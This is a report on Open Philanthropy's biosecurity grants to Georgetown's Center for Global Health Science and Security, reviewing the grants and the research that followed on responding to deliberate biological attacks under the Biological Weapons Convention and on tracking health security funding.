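# Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants to Georgetown's Center for Global Health Science and Security

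## The four grants, their amounts, dates and purposes

The Center for Global Health Science and Security (GHSS) is a research centre at Georgetown University Medical Center in Washington, DC. Its staff study how countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks and other public health emergencies. Between March 2017 and March 2020, the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended four grants to the centre, totalling $7,144,627. The grants were part of its programme on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, which covers dangerous natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. The most notable research that followed was on planning for deliberate biological attacks and on tracking the money that governments and other donors put into health security.

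### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), so the first GHSS grant was made in the last months of the partnership. It was then called the Open Philanthropy Project, and it announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are*, it has directed over $7 billion in grants since 2014. The GHSS grants make up about 0.1% of that.

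Open Philanthropy "recommended" grants in the literal sense. Its staff investigate a possible grant and argue for it to senior colleagues, and a separate body then does the legal checks and pays. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, that body was most commonly the Good Ventures Foundation, which has no full-time staff and relies on research by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. A recommendation almost always leads to payment. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* reports that over 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants went on to receive money.

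Good Ventures has an entry for the 2017 grant, titled *Center for Global Health Science and Security*, and entries for the February 2018 and March 2020 grants. No entry has been found for the February 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy also used donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that another charity holds and pays out on a donor's advice), so it is uncertain who paid that grant.

### The centre in 2017

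GHSS was six months old when it received the first grant, but its team was already established. Its leaders, Rebecca Katz and Julie Fischer, had moved with their team from George Washington University in the summer of 2016, after more than a decade of work on how countries should respond to outbreaks, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *GUMC Launches Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2016). Katz had advised the US State Department since 2004 on matters including the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975. Fischer, a microbiologist, had run the global health security programme at Stimson, a Washington think tank, from 2007 to 2012, according to NAEM's short biography *Julie Fischer*. Erin Sorrell, a virologist, and Claire Standley, a disease ecologist, came with them. In 2017, Open Philanthropy counted "four experts"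 and several support staff at GHSS, and the experts were presumably these four.

The team built its work around the International Health Regulations, the binding World Health Organization rules that require countries to be able to detect, report and respond to health emergencies. Federal money had paid for parts of that work in 22 countries, from Guinea to Vietnam. In early 2017, most of the centre's income still came from US government contracts and grants for specific training and capacity-building projects abroad. Open Philanthropy's case for the first grant started from the fact that this kind of funding keeps a small centre busy with work that government agencies have chosen.

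### Amounts, durations and end dates

| Date | Amount | Duration | Stated purpose | Grant investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $3,500,000 | Three years | General support, mostly for three activities: response to biological attacks, laboratory capacity for disease surveillance, and a review and audit of the Global Health Security Agenda | Not named |
| February 2018 | $44,627 | Not stated | General support, to collect data on Libya's pandemic preparedness | Jaime Yassif |
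| February 2020 | $1,200,000 | One year | General support, and project activities on deliberate events and global health security | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| March 2020 | $2,400,000 | Two years | The same, as an "exit grant" | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |

An exit grant is a funder's last planned grant to an organisation, and it gives the recipient notice and time to find other money. Open Philanthropy kept its funding of GHSS roughly level as it left, though some funders reduce theirs. The 2017 grant works out at about $1.17 million a year, and the February 2020 grant and the exit grant both work out at $1.2 million a year. Open Philanthropy recommended the two 2020 grants about a month apart, and together they provide $3.6 million over three years, about the same as the 2017 grant.

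The funding's end date has to be inferred. If the three large grants ran one after another from March 2017, the money would have lasted until about March 2023. If each 2020 grant ran from its own award date, the last would have finished in about March 2022. Neither date is firm, because recipients can often spend more slowly than planned. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* allows for extensions at no extra cost, and some awards have no termination date, so the recipient spends until the money is gone.

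### The reasoning in 2017

*Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017) contains nearly everything Open Philanthropy has published about why it backed GHSS. The centre planned to spend most of the $3.5 million on three activities.

1. **Response to biological attacks.** GHSS would work to improve the international community's capacity to respond to them. Open Philanthropy gave this a single line, with no account of what was wrong with existing arrangements.
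2. **Laboratory capacity for surveillance.** GHSS would research the best ways to build up laboratories within national biosurveillance systems, which are a country's means of spotting outbreaks early. Donors had already spent heavily on such systems, and in Open Philanthropy's view the results were fragmented. It blamed a lack of comprehensive evidence on how to build a fast and effective system, and the tendency of each donor to pick projects that suited its own narrow objectives.
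3. **A review and financial audit of the Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA).** The GHSA is a partnership of governments and other bodies, launched in 2014, to build countries' capacity against infectious disease threats. It was organising hundreds of millions of dollars in donor funding. Governments had led most of the discussion, and Open Philanthropy knew of no independent analysis of the process or of how the money was being used.

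The audit filled a gap in existing measures of preparedness. Since 2016, countries have been able to request a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary review in which outside and domestic experts score a country's health security capacities from 1 (none) to 5 (sustained). A JEE score measures what a country can do at a given moment, but not which donor paid for what or whether the spending made any difference. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Georgetown Global Health Center Receives $3.5M Grant for Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) describes the task more broadly than the funder did, as a review and audit of "donor funding for global health security", with no mention of the GHSA.

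Most of what remained would go to one or more further projects, which GHSS would choose in consultation with Open Philanthropy. Some would pay for research into new project ideas, and a small amount for minor infrastructure improvements. Overheads were probably a small share of the grant. Coefficient Giving now limits a university's indirect costs to 10 percent of direct costs. If the same limit applied in 2017, Georgetown could have used at most about $318,000 of the $3.5 million for overheads.

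Open Philanthropy gave five reasons for the grant:

- The three activities matched its own priorities in biosecurity.
- Katz and Fischer were internationally recognised experts on the International Health Regulations and on building health security capacity. Their skills and connections made good results likely, on these projects and on others that they might develop later.
- The grant would free slightly over half of core staff time for research on questions that mattered to Open Philanthropy. GHSS already wanted to move towards "big-picture, policy-oriented research", and the funder thought the centre would contribute more that way than through training contracts.
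- It would build capacity for analysis and advocacy outside government, which Open Philanthropy wanted for the field in general.
- Few other centres studied similar topics, and to Open Philanthropy's knowledge most of those did little or no work on biosecurity.

The point about staff time is the most important reason because it concerns what would have happened without the grant. If government contracts had continued to take up the researchers' time, the three projects would presumably have been delayed or scaled back. It is also the only reason that includes a number. If "core staff" meant the four researchers, slightly over half of their time equals a little more than two full-time staff, for about $1.17 million a year, though the money had other uses too. GHSS could have checked its payroll to see whether the grant freed that much time, but neither GHSS nor Open Philanthropy has published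 an answer.

Most of the evidence for these reasons came from the applicant. Open Philanthropy spoke by phone several times with the centre's leaders and read the proposals, budgets and track records they supplied. It mentioned no outside referees and listed no doubts about the grant. That is fairly thin public evidence for a $3.5 million grant, even if the staff who made the decision knew the field well enough to judge the team themselves.

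### The later grants

The February 2018 grant added to the first. Open Philanthropy recommended $44,627 for GHSS to collect data on Libya's capacity to deal with a pandemic and to develop a model process for other countries in the region where instability or conflict makes data hard to get. Libya was one of the 22 countries where the team had already worked. The grant was "discretionary", meaning it came from a small pool that certain senior programme staff can use without the standard approval process.

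Open Philanthropy explained the 2020 grants far more briefly. Its published account of each is three sentences long and gives no reasons, list of activities or assessment of what the first three years had produced. In February it described the $1.2 million as a further year "at the current funding level" and as a successor to its February 2018 support. That 2018 grant was only $44,627, for Libya, so the "current funding level" can only be that of the 2017 grant. In March it said the $2.4 million was an exit grant that would give GHSS about two years of operating support, but did not explain why it was leaving.

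Both 2020 grants were for general support and for work on "deliberate events and global health security". "Deliberate events" covers the attack-response work of 2017, and "global health security" is broad enough to include the audit, the laboratory research or almost anything else the centre did. The descriptions no longer mention laboratory capacity, but they are so short that this may not mean GHSS had finished or dropped that work.

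Despite this brevity, staff may well have judged the work in detail in early 2020, but only their decision is public. Under Coefficient Giving's present procedure, an investigator considering a renewal examines progress since the previous grant and, for most grants, checks in with the recipient periodically, commonly every six months. Those exchanges are private, and by default the funder doesn't ask for formal written reports.

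Open Philanthropy seems to have ended its support for GHSS, as it said it would. The 25 newest grants in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, which date from 2023 to 2025, include none to GHSS. Open Philanthropy did recommend a later biosecurity grant of $3.33 million through Georgetown University, but it was for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology to study biological research that could be used for harm as well as good. Coefficient Giving has since replaced its single grants database with a separate one for each of its funds. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these databases include "the vast majority" of grants but not all, so the absence of an entry for GHSS would not prove that it received no later grant.

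The centre has continued to operate since the grants ended, with Katz still as director. Its *About Us* page reports more than 95 external funding awards since 2017. Georgetown University Medical Center's *All Posts* includes, among news filed under GHSS, a $12.5 million National Science Foundation award from August 2022, which is more than the four grants combined. That award was for a Georgetown-led global team to set up an institute on how new viruses emerge, and the centre's share of it is unclear.

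### General support and the problem of attribution

All four grants are labelled "general support", which ordinarily means money for an organisation's work as a whole rather than for one project. These grants gave GHSS less freedom than the label suggests, though more than a government contract would have. GHSS had named the main uses of the 2017 money in advance and was to choose further projects with the funder. The Libya grant paid for a single piece of work. The 2020 grants combined general support with two broad themes.

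Even so, it is hard to trace grants like these to specific results. The money goes largely to salaries, and a researcher paid half by Open Philanthropy and half by a federal contract may write a paper using data from the contract and time funded by the grant. GHSS has published more than 200 peer-reviewed articles since 2017, and no public account shows which of the 95 or more awards supported each one. A paper's subject doesn't reliably identify its funder either. Katz continued to advise the State Department until 2019, so a paper from those years on the response to a biological attack could have had more than one funder.

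For that reason, this report counts an output as funded by the grants only if a paper, report or grant page identifies Open Philanthropy as a funder. This rule probably misses some of what the grants paid for. Coefficient Giving tells its grantees that they may acknowledge it in publications according to the customs of their field, but "if you would rather leave it out, that's fine too." If Open Philanthropy had the same policy between 2017 and 2020, some papers it helped fund will not mention it. The rule can also overstate the grants' role, since an acknowledgement doesn't show whether the funder covered most of a project or a few weeks of one author's time.

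## Planning the international response to a deliberate biological attack

*Mapping stakeholders and policies in response to deliberate biological events* (Katz, Graeden and colleagues, 2018) details the problem that GHSS's work on biological attacks starts from. A deliberate biological event is an outbreak that someone causes by releasing a biological agent on purpose. As in a natural outbreak, health workers have to find cases, treat patients, identify the pathogen and stop it spreading. But the release is also a crime or an act of war, so police or international investigators will try to find out who did it, and their work can obstruct the health response. They may restrict access to a site, withhold data or change the chain of command. Aid organisations may need extra guards, or different life insurance for their staff. It can also take a long time to establish that an outbreak was deliberate.

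Under Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), member states must "provide or support assistance" to any member that asks for it, if the UN Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has exposed that member to danger. Any of the Council's five permanent members could presumably block that decision. When Katz and colleagues wrote, the treaty had been in force for over 40 years and still had no documented procedure for requesting or providing assistance.

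The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also had no organisation to run a response. The treaty on chemical weapons has a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with its own experts. The BWC has the Implementation Support Unit, a UN office that states set up in 2006 with three full-time staff.

### The map of mandates

In September 2017, six months after the first grant, international experts discussed the problem at Wilton Park, a British conference centre. They agreed that someone should work out which organisations would take part in a response and clarify how Article VII would operate. Katz and her GHSS colleagues took on this work with Talus Analytics, a US data company.

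The team searched academic databases and the websites of UN agencies and other international bodies for documents that give anyone a role in responding to a suspected attack. Several researchers screened the results and discussed disagreements until they agreed. The team defined "policy" broadly, and the documents it included range from the BWC and the International Health Regulations to INTERPOL's constitution and the charter of Médecins Sans Frontières.

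They then wrote a timeline of a hypothetical outbreak, from the first cases through confirmation of an attack to recovery. They linked each document to the event that would trigger it and to the organisations that would then have to act. The database connects 56 policies with 52 stakeholders (governments, UN agencies, charities and companies) and sorts the stakeholders' roles into public health, humanitarian aid, security and governance. GHSS and Talus published it as an interactive online tool.

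The early stages of the response mainly involve national ministries and national law. The first suspicion of deliberate use triggers more policies than any other event, and once investigators confirm an attack, the mix of organisations involved shifts from health bodies towards those concerned with governance. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's humanitarian affairs office have unusually many mandates. But WHO has a very limited role in security, and the security organisations tend to have no other role. Katz and colleagues found no organisation with a mandate to lead the whole response, and no policy that governs all of it. Most of the documents apply to only one class of organisation, such as UN agencies.

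They suggested two ways to fill the gap. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, where UN agencies and large aid organisations coordinate their emergency work, could update its guidance and give authority to a specific UN body, such as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Alternatively, the Health Cluster Guide, a handbook for coordinating health work in humanitarian crises, could be revised to cover deliberate events. Either change would be much easier than amending a treaty, but would not settle how a state invokes Article VII or what the Security Council does with the request.

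The study covers written mandates, which may differ from what organisations would do in a crisis. Because it counts documents, a body with many resolutions looks prominent even if it has no staff to send. Katz and colleagues left overlaps and conflicts between mandates for later work. They also deferred the question of how each body is funded, and suggested GHSS's separate health security funding tracker as a starting point. They left out military, political and economic reactions to an attack, which could matter a great deal if the suspect were a state.

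Even so, the main finding is probably right. The search could have missed a classified plan or an informal understanding between agency heads, but a public mandate to lead the whole response would be hard to overlook.

The study's funding statement lists a grant from Open Philanthropy to Georgetown University. This was almost certainly the $3.5 million grant, because Open Philanthropy's only other grant to GHSS by then was the small one for Libya.

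### The Munich exercise

GHSS and its partners next put the question of leadership to people who had run some of these institutions. GHSS's *Tabletop Exercise on the International Response to Deliberate Biological Events* dates the exercise to 14 February 2019, just before the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and defence leaders. The partners were Talus Analytics; the Center for Global Development, a think tank; and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

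*A Spreading Plague* (Cameron, Katz et al., 2019) reported the results. Eighteen current and former leaders took part, including former heads of the OPCW, UN peacekeeping and the UN's humanitarian office. In the scenario, a fictional country asks WHO for help with an unusual outbreak and then asks the UN Secretary-General to investigate an alleged attack. Later a terrorist group claims responsibility, and intelligence reports point to a possible state sponsor. Each development brings in more institutions, and the organisers kept asking who was in charge of what.

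They had two past failures in mind. In 2013, UN investigators of chemical attacks in Syria had to improvise most of their procedures. In 2014, the UN created a special mission to command its response to Ebola in West Africa, and critics judged the mission ineffective.

All the participants agreed that WHO would probably lead the health response but was poorly suited to coordinate everything else. They disagreed about who should. Some wanted the UN to designate one facilitator in advance, because someone appointed mid-crisis would start without staff or plans, and because a standing facilitator might deter attackers. Others preferred to choose a leader to fit the event, and warned that a facilitator who ran their own operations would confuse the agencies already at work.

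The participants also disagreed about the investigation, largely according to their professional backgrounds. Those from public health and humanitarian work generally thought it should come second to the medical response. Those from security thought finding the attacker was vital to preventing another attack, and some wanted a "firewall" between the investigators' information and the health workers'. Health leaders feared this would slow efforts to stop the outbreak. The group didn't think creating a biological equivalent of the OPCW was politically feasible.

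The organisers made five main recommendations:

1. The UN Secretary-General's office should designate a permanent facilitator or unit to coordinate the response to deliberate and other unusual biological events. It would bring the agencies together and plan with them, but have no field operations of its own.
2. By December 2019, the Secretary-General should appoint a temporary expert panel to fill gaps in the existing arrangements. Its tasks would include a fuller mapping of UN roles, for which the organisers pointed to GHSS's map.
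3. The Secretary-General and the head of WHO should hold a meeting in 2020 on how to share genetic data quickly during an attack.
4. The UN should maintain and regularly practise a formal process for investigating alleged attacks, with a stronger team that it can send quickly.
5. Governments should rapidly increase spending on their own preparedness.

The first recommendation takes a side in the argument over a permanent facilitator, and Cameron and colleagues say that the recommendations are their own, not the participants'. The exercise is good evidence that experienced officials did not agree on who would lead, but much weaker evidence for a permanent facilitator. The scenario was also easy in one respect, because the fictional government cooperated with the UN throughout.

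The GHSS grants deserve only partial credit for the exercise. Cameron and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and a Canadian government programme, and write that the exercise "would not have been possible" without them. They don't say which organisation received Open Philanthropy's money. It could have come through GHSS or through NTI, which also had Open Philanthropy grants. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the exercise, GHSS staff helped to design and run it, and Katz co-wrote the report.

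### GHSS at the treaty's meetings

When BWC member states met in Geneva in August 2018 to discuss assistance after an attack, GHSS and NTI also held a side event there on 15 August. According to NTI (2018), they demonstrated the map, previewed the Munich exercise and presented new research on how states and organisations ask for help.

That research addressed the missing procedure. GHSS's slides *Assistance Following a Deliberate Biological Event* (2018) compare how six countries and ten international organisations handle requests for assistance. Eleven of the 16 had standard forms, guidelines and templates. Most had a legal or policy basis for the process and named the responsible authority in advance. GHSS found most of the elements of earlier proposals for an Article VII request form in these templates. It suggested adding an estimate of the number of people affected, a forecast for the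 next 24, 48 and 72 hours, and the point of entry for incoming aid.

GHSS also recommended that states choose a centre in advance to receive requests and coordinate the response, keep an up-to-date database of available resources, and decide what would cause responsibility to pass from one body to another. The slides credit an Open Philanthropy grant to GHSS, so Open Philanthropy clearly funded this work. The grant presumably also funded the white paper on the subject that GHSS released at the meeting.

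The states did not adopt a procedure that year. In December 2018, GHSS and six other contributors drafted the *Joint NGO Statement to Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* on behalf of more than 40 individuals and institutions. They noted that there was "still no agreement" on how to implement Article VII, urged states to adopt a process for requests, and offered to keep supplying research and model forms.

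GHSS's *Responding to Deliberate Biological Events* lists the center's later contributions to international meetings. In 2019, GHSS gave presentations on the Munich exercise and a database of assistance at the experts' meeting on assistance, as an invited "Friend of the Meeting". At the annual meeting of member states that December, it released another white paper and delivered a statement. In 2021, Alexandra Phelan of GHSS delivered part of a joint NGO statement in Mandarin at the experts' meeting. At that year's meeting of member states, she spoke in support of Article VII and of UN investigations into alleged attacks.

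GHSS also compiled a *Catalogue of Civil Society Assistance to States Parties* (2019) with the Stimson Center, the think tank where Fischer had once worked. Its 18 entries describe help that universities, charities and consultants could offer governments, such as drafting laws or training laboratory staff, and give a contact for each. But the catalogue supports Article X, which deals with peaceful cooperation in biology, and few of the entries would be of much use to a country under attack. Its introduction doesn't name a funder. The two organisations later compiled a 2023 edition, which the Stimson Center included in its *Catalogue of Civil Society Assistance for BWC States Parties* (2024).

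### Article VII in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there is still no working mechanism for assistance under Article VII, though there is a draft of one. In 2022, member states created a working group to strengthen the treaty, and Article VII was one of its seven topics. The group first discussed it substantively in August 2024, according to CBW Events' *Discussions on assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024), one of a series of independent reports on the negotiations.

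The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair submitted that October, contains two practical measures. States would adopt voluntary guidelines that an attacked state could use as a template for the information it sends to the Security Council. The Implementation Support Unit would build and maintain a database of needs and offers, including mobile laboratories, response teams and individual experts. States had supported such a database in 2016, but in 2025 the chair was still asking them to assign the work to the unit and fund it.

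Progress since then has been slow. In December 2025, governments could not agree even on the programme of work or rules of procedure for the BWC Meeting of States Parties, according to its *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Two months later, CBW Events still described the Article VII database as "proposed", and delegates were discussing whether to merge it with other databases in a single portal.

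By August 2026, negotiators had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the working group's draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The recommendations on assistance were among the more settled parts. UNODA reports that states had adopted them "ad referendum", meaning they accepted the wording on the assumption that they would later accept the whole document, and are not bound by it if they don't.

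The working group decides by consensus. The main disputes remaining in August were about other matters, such as trade sanctions and verification. Its final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and any report it adopts goes to a review conference in 2027.

Even if states fully adopted the October 2025 draft, the gap that Katz and colleagues found in 2018 would remain. The guidelines and all offers of help would be voluntary, and no organisation would be responsible for leading a response. States would only "continue to explore" cooperation with international organisations, including a possible coordinating role for the UN.

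Both the draft and GHSS's 2018 recommendations include a request template and a database of resources, but this is poor evidence that GHSS influenced the draft. States backed the database before GHSS received its first grant, and GHSS presented its findings as support for earlier proposals. The draft's recommendations on Article VII don't mention GHSS. Neither does UNODA's description of its US-funded 2026 project on Article VII, which included a workshop in May and a tabletop exercise in July, nor a published summary of the project's final publication, *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

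GHSS may still have had an effect. The working group's draft acknowledges papers from governments and briefings from intergovernmental bodies, so a diplomat could have used an idea from GHSS without the draft crediting it. By August 2026, Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, who co-wrote the 2018 study and helped with the Munich exercise, was continuing this kind of work at RAND, a US research organisation. She spoke at a side event in Geneva on RAND's own tabletop exercise, which its designers intended to inform the talks on Article VII.

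## Tracking health security money and testing what it achieves

GHSS's other main line of work was on health security funding. In 2017 the centre promised Open Philanthropy a review and financial audit of the Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA). It later published a database of health security funding and a series of papers that use it, including one that tests whether the money improved countries' capacities.

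### The tracking dashboard

Most major areas of global health already had a comprehensive funding tracker, but health security didn't. WHO ran a website with a global overview, but it had no data on individual projects. GHSS and Talus Analytics, its partner on the map of mandates, built the Global Health Security Tracking Dashboard to fill the gap. *Tracking the Flow of Funds in Global Health Security* (Katz, Graeden and colleagues, 2019) explains how it worked.

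The team combined six public sources:

- the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), a voluntary registry of aid projects
- a US government report on its GHSA spending
- NTI's tracker of funding commitments
- WHO's emergency contingency fund
- records of aid for recovery from Ebola
- a compendium of assistance under Article X of the BWC

The transactions ran from January 2014 to June 2018. For each one, the team recorded the funder, the recipient, the year, the amount and whether the money came under the GHSA. They separated commitments (official public promises of a specified amount) from disbursements (funds the recipient has received). They also listed in-kind support, such as the loan of staff.

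The team then matched each project to the 19 "core capacities" in the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), among them laboratories, immunisation and food safety, so users could compare the money a country had received for a capacity with its score. Mali, for example, had the lowest possible score for dealing with antimicrobial resistance. Many funders called this work a priority, but the database listed no disbursements to Mali for it from 2014 to 2018.

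Commitments were spread very unevenly across capacities. Katz and colleagues counted over 3,000 for workforce development, from more than 45 funders to more than 170 recipients, but fewer than 20 for biosafety and biosecurity, which means keeping dangerous pathogens contained and out of the wrong hands. These are counts of commitments, not dollar amounts, and they depend partly on labelling. According to Georgetown GHS Tracking's *Technical Appendix* (2024), software labelled the IATI projects by searching their descriptions for set terms. Many kinds of health project include some training, so workforce development probably gets more matches than a specialised field like biosafety. Still, labelling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

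Open Philanthropy helped pay for the tool. The appendix credits grants from Open Philanthropy and the Skoll Foundation, while the project's code page, GHSS's *Global Health Security Tracking*, mentions only Open Philanthropy. Neither gives amounts. The project may have begun before the grant. The appendix dates the site's launch to 2017, but *Follow the money* (Robertson, Graeden and colleagues, 2024) says the platform was "created in 2016", which would be before Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant in March 2017.

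The dashboard is only part of what GHSS had promised. A financial audit would check a funder's claims against accounts, contracts or receipts, and a review of the GHSA would assess whether its process worked. The dashboard collects what funders and others have reported, and the team checked mainly for duplicates and wrong labels. Users could usefully filter for GHSA money, but they couldn't find out whether a ministry had spent it as intended. The tool better fits the broader description of the task that Georgetown University Medical Center gave in 2017. No title in GHSS's *Publications* list, which runs to May 2026, looks like a review or audit of the GHSA.

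### An index of unmet need

The dashboard also had an index to show where needs might still be unmet. For each country it calculates:

10 + log₁₀(1 + dollars received) / (5.01 − JEE score)

The numerator grows slowly with the money a country has received, because a logarithm rises by only one when the money rises tenfold. The denominator is the maximum score of 5 minus the country's score, plus 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. A high result is supposed to mean that needs are met.

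A country that has received $1 million and scores 2 gets an index value of 11.99. With $10 million and the same score, it would get 12.33. With $1 million and a score of 3, it would get 12.99. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the index is more sensitive to scores than to money. A country with a score of 2 would need about $966 million to reach 12.99. With $1 million and a score of 5, a country would get 610.

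The index fails when the database lists no money for a country. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the fraction is zero and the result is 10, whatever the country's score. A country with no capacity and a country with full capacity then both rank at the bottom, as the places where needs are least met. This affects wealthy countries that receive no aid, and it also affects countries whose donors don't report, because the formula treats a missing record as zero dollars. Subtracting need from money, instead of dividing money by need, would have avoided the problem. The index also ignores population, so $1 million counts the same in a small country as in a large one.

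The result makes sense for Mali, which had both a low score and no recorded money. But the map is a poor guide to where a donor should spend next, and its users would do better to look at the scores and dollar amounts separately.

### Does the money improve capacity?

The index rests on the assumption that money meets needs. Boyce, Meyer and colleagues tested this in *Financial Assistance for Health Security* (2021) and believed they were the first to publish such a test. They list Open Philanthropy as a funder and say it had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

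They compared the dashboard's disbursements for 2014 to 2018 with evaluation scores for 59 countries, 31 of them in WHO's African region. They left out high-income countries, countries in conflict and the three countries worst hit by the West African Ebola epidemic, where it was hard to separate emergency aid from long-term investment. They sorted the countries' scores for each of 12 capacities into four levels, then tested whether countries that had received more money for a capacity tended to be at a higher level. They counted money from the evaluation year, the year before and two years before separately, and adjusted for population, national income, region and evaluation year.

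Boyce and colleagues used a Bayesian ordinal regression. "Ordinal" means that the model uses the order of the four levels without assuming equal steps between them. "Bayesian" means that it starts from an assumption about each effect and updates it with the data, to give a range of plausible values and their probabilities. They assumed that the effects of money were probably close to zero. Without this assumption, the model could produce extreme estimates, because a country's funding is similar from one year to the next, which makes the effect of each year hard to separate. They called the evidence strong if there was at least a 95 percent probability that an effect was positive, or at least a 95 percent probability that it was negative.

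Five capacities had a positive association with money. The table compares a country at the 25th percentile of funding with one at the 75th.

| Capacity | When the money arrived | Funding, 25th percentile | Funding, 75th percentile | Estimated probability of a one-level improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoonotic disease (spread from animals) | Same year | $1.42 million | $43.10 million | 58.8% → 75.7% |
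| Legislation | One year before | $0.39 million | $9.29 million | 67.9% → 74.0% |
| Laboratories | One year before | About $0 | $0.26 million | 63.9% → 67.4% |
| Workforce | One year before | $0.31 million | $9.16 million | 64.7% → 69.2% |
| Risk communication | One year before | About $0 | $3.53 million | 54.1% → 69.8% |

The differences in funding reported in the paper's text are a tenth of those in its table. For legislation, the difference is $890,000 in the text and $8.9 million in the table. The table is almost certainly right, because it fits the regression results. By the study's own estimate, an extra $8.9 million for legislation would raise a probability of 68 percent to about 76 percent, close to the 74 percent reported, while an extra $890,000 would raise it by only about one percentage point. A reader who relied on the text would think aid was ten times as cost-effective as the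 study found.

In two areas, laboratory capacity and emergency response, countries that had received more money two years earlier tended to have lower levels. Boyce and colleagues advise caution about the laboratory result, because most of the countries had no laboratory funding that could be analysed over two years. They add that the gain after one year (0.618 on the model's scale, per million dollars) is larger than the loss after two (0.409), so the overall effect may be good. But they leave out the estimate for the same year, a loss of 0.169. Including it brings the total to about 0.04, which is close to zero.

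They found no measurable effect on the other six capacities: coordination, antimicrobial resistance, food safety, biosafety, surveillance and response preparedness. They call this "concerning", since donors assume their money will produce measurable gains. In some cases, though, the data were too limited to show an effect either way. The plausible range for money's effect on coordination in the same year ran from −4.7 to +4.4, which is compatible with aid being very helpful or very harmful. Preparedness arguably belongs with the negative effects, because there was a 95.7 percent probability that money from two years earlier had a negative effect on it, which passes the 95 percent test. Money also had no clear association with countries' overall scores at any delay.

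Some of the findings are probably due to chance. If money made no difference, each estimate would still have about a one in ten chance of passing the test, because it can pass in either direction. With 12 capacities and three delays there are 36 estimates, so roughly three or four would pass by chance. Seven passed by the paper's count, or eight with preparedness. Some of these effects are probably real, but perhaps half are flukes. The result for legislation, with a 99.9 percent probability of a positive effect, is the least likely to be a fluke.

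Boyce and colleagues' main caveat is that donors may send more money to the countries where capacity is worst, which would make aid look less effective than it is. They think their estimates are probably too low for this reason. The estimates could also be too high if donors prefer governments that already work well. The study can't determine which is true because it has no comparable scores for the same country over time. It compares better-funded countries with worse-funded ones, so the "improvement" in the table is a difference between countries rather than an observed change within them. It also leaves out what governments spent from their own budgets.

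Money that raises a country's health security score may not make the country safer. Boyce and colleagues note that the United Kingdom and the United States did well in health security assessments and then responded relatively poorly to COVID-19.

The study was still worth doing, and the team published its code and data so that others could check the work. But the results are too fragile to justify, for example, moving money towards legislation or away from surveillance.

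### Following the money through COVID-19

Robertson and colleagues used a later version of the database, with 1.6 million transactions from about 130,000 projects, to study how funding changed between 2016 and 2022. Donors disbursed over $165 billion for preparedness in those seven years. Since 2009, they had also disbursed over $76 billion in response to specific international emergencies, including more than $65 billion for COVID-19.

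The pandemic hardly changed how donors divided the preparedness money. Africa received about 70 percent of it throughout. Most capacities also kept a stable share, but immunisation's rose from 15 percent in 2021 to 40 percent in 2022 as countries vaccinated against COVID-19. Between 2016 and 2019, ten donors provided almost 90 percent of the money. Robertson and colleagues conclude that funders had not yet adjusted their strategies to the lessons of the pandemic, such as the need to invest in health workers.

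The $165 billion total depends heavily on what counts as health security. Only a little over half of the money matched a JEE capacity. The rest, about $80 billion, went to work such as HIV and malaria programmes, women's health and basic nutrition, or to projects with descriptions too vague to classify. Some of this spending surely helps in an outbreak, but a stricter definition would cut the total nearly in half.

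Estimates of COVID-19 aid vary widely too. Robertson and colleagues estimated $60 billion for 2020 and 2021, while the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated $38 billion for the same years. The Centre for Disaster Protection estimated $80 billion for 2020 alone, but included loans and suspended debt payments. Robertson and colleagues also lacked figures for governments' domestic spending, which grew sharply during the pandemic, so they could not tell whether the emergency money had left any lasting capacity.

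GHSS stopped updating the database in December 2022, according to Georgetown GHS Tracking. Open Philanthropy's money would have run out around then, though GHSS has given no reason for stopping. The data remain public, and anyone with the funds could continue the work. The newest entries are four years old, and the database doesn't include the first grants from the Pandemic Fund. The World Bank set up the fund in 2022 to pay for preparedness, and the fund awarded $337 million in its first round.

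GHSS added sources on Chinese aid, private companies and COVID-19 to the database before it stopped. But the current version excludes commitments and support in kind, so users can no longer compare what donors promised with what they paid. That comparison was the part of the 2019 design closest to an audit. Katz and colleagues had hoped the dashboard would encourage "mutual accountability" among funders, which is difficult when the data don't show whether donors kept their promises.

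### The laboratory review and the Libya project

The 2017 grant was also supposed to pay for research into the best ways to build laboratory capacity for disease surveillance. No published review of that kind has turned up. The nearest titles in GHSS's *Publications* are a 2019 paper on how Guinea set up a national system for sending specimens to laboratories and a short 2020 article on laboratory diagnostics. The Guinea paper covers only one country, and federal money may well have paid for that work, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published an earlier GHSS report on the same system. GHSS could have done the review and shared it privately, or used the research in other papers. The laboratory results in Boyce and colleagues are relevant, but they concern whether money helps rather than how to build a good laboratory network.

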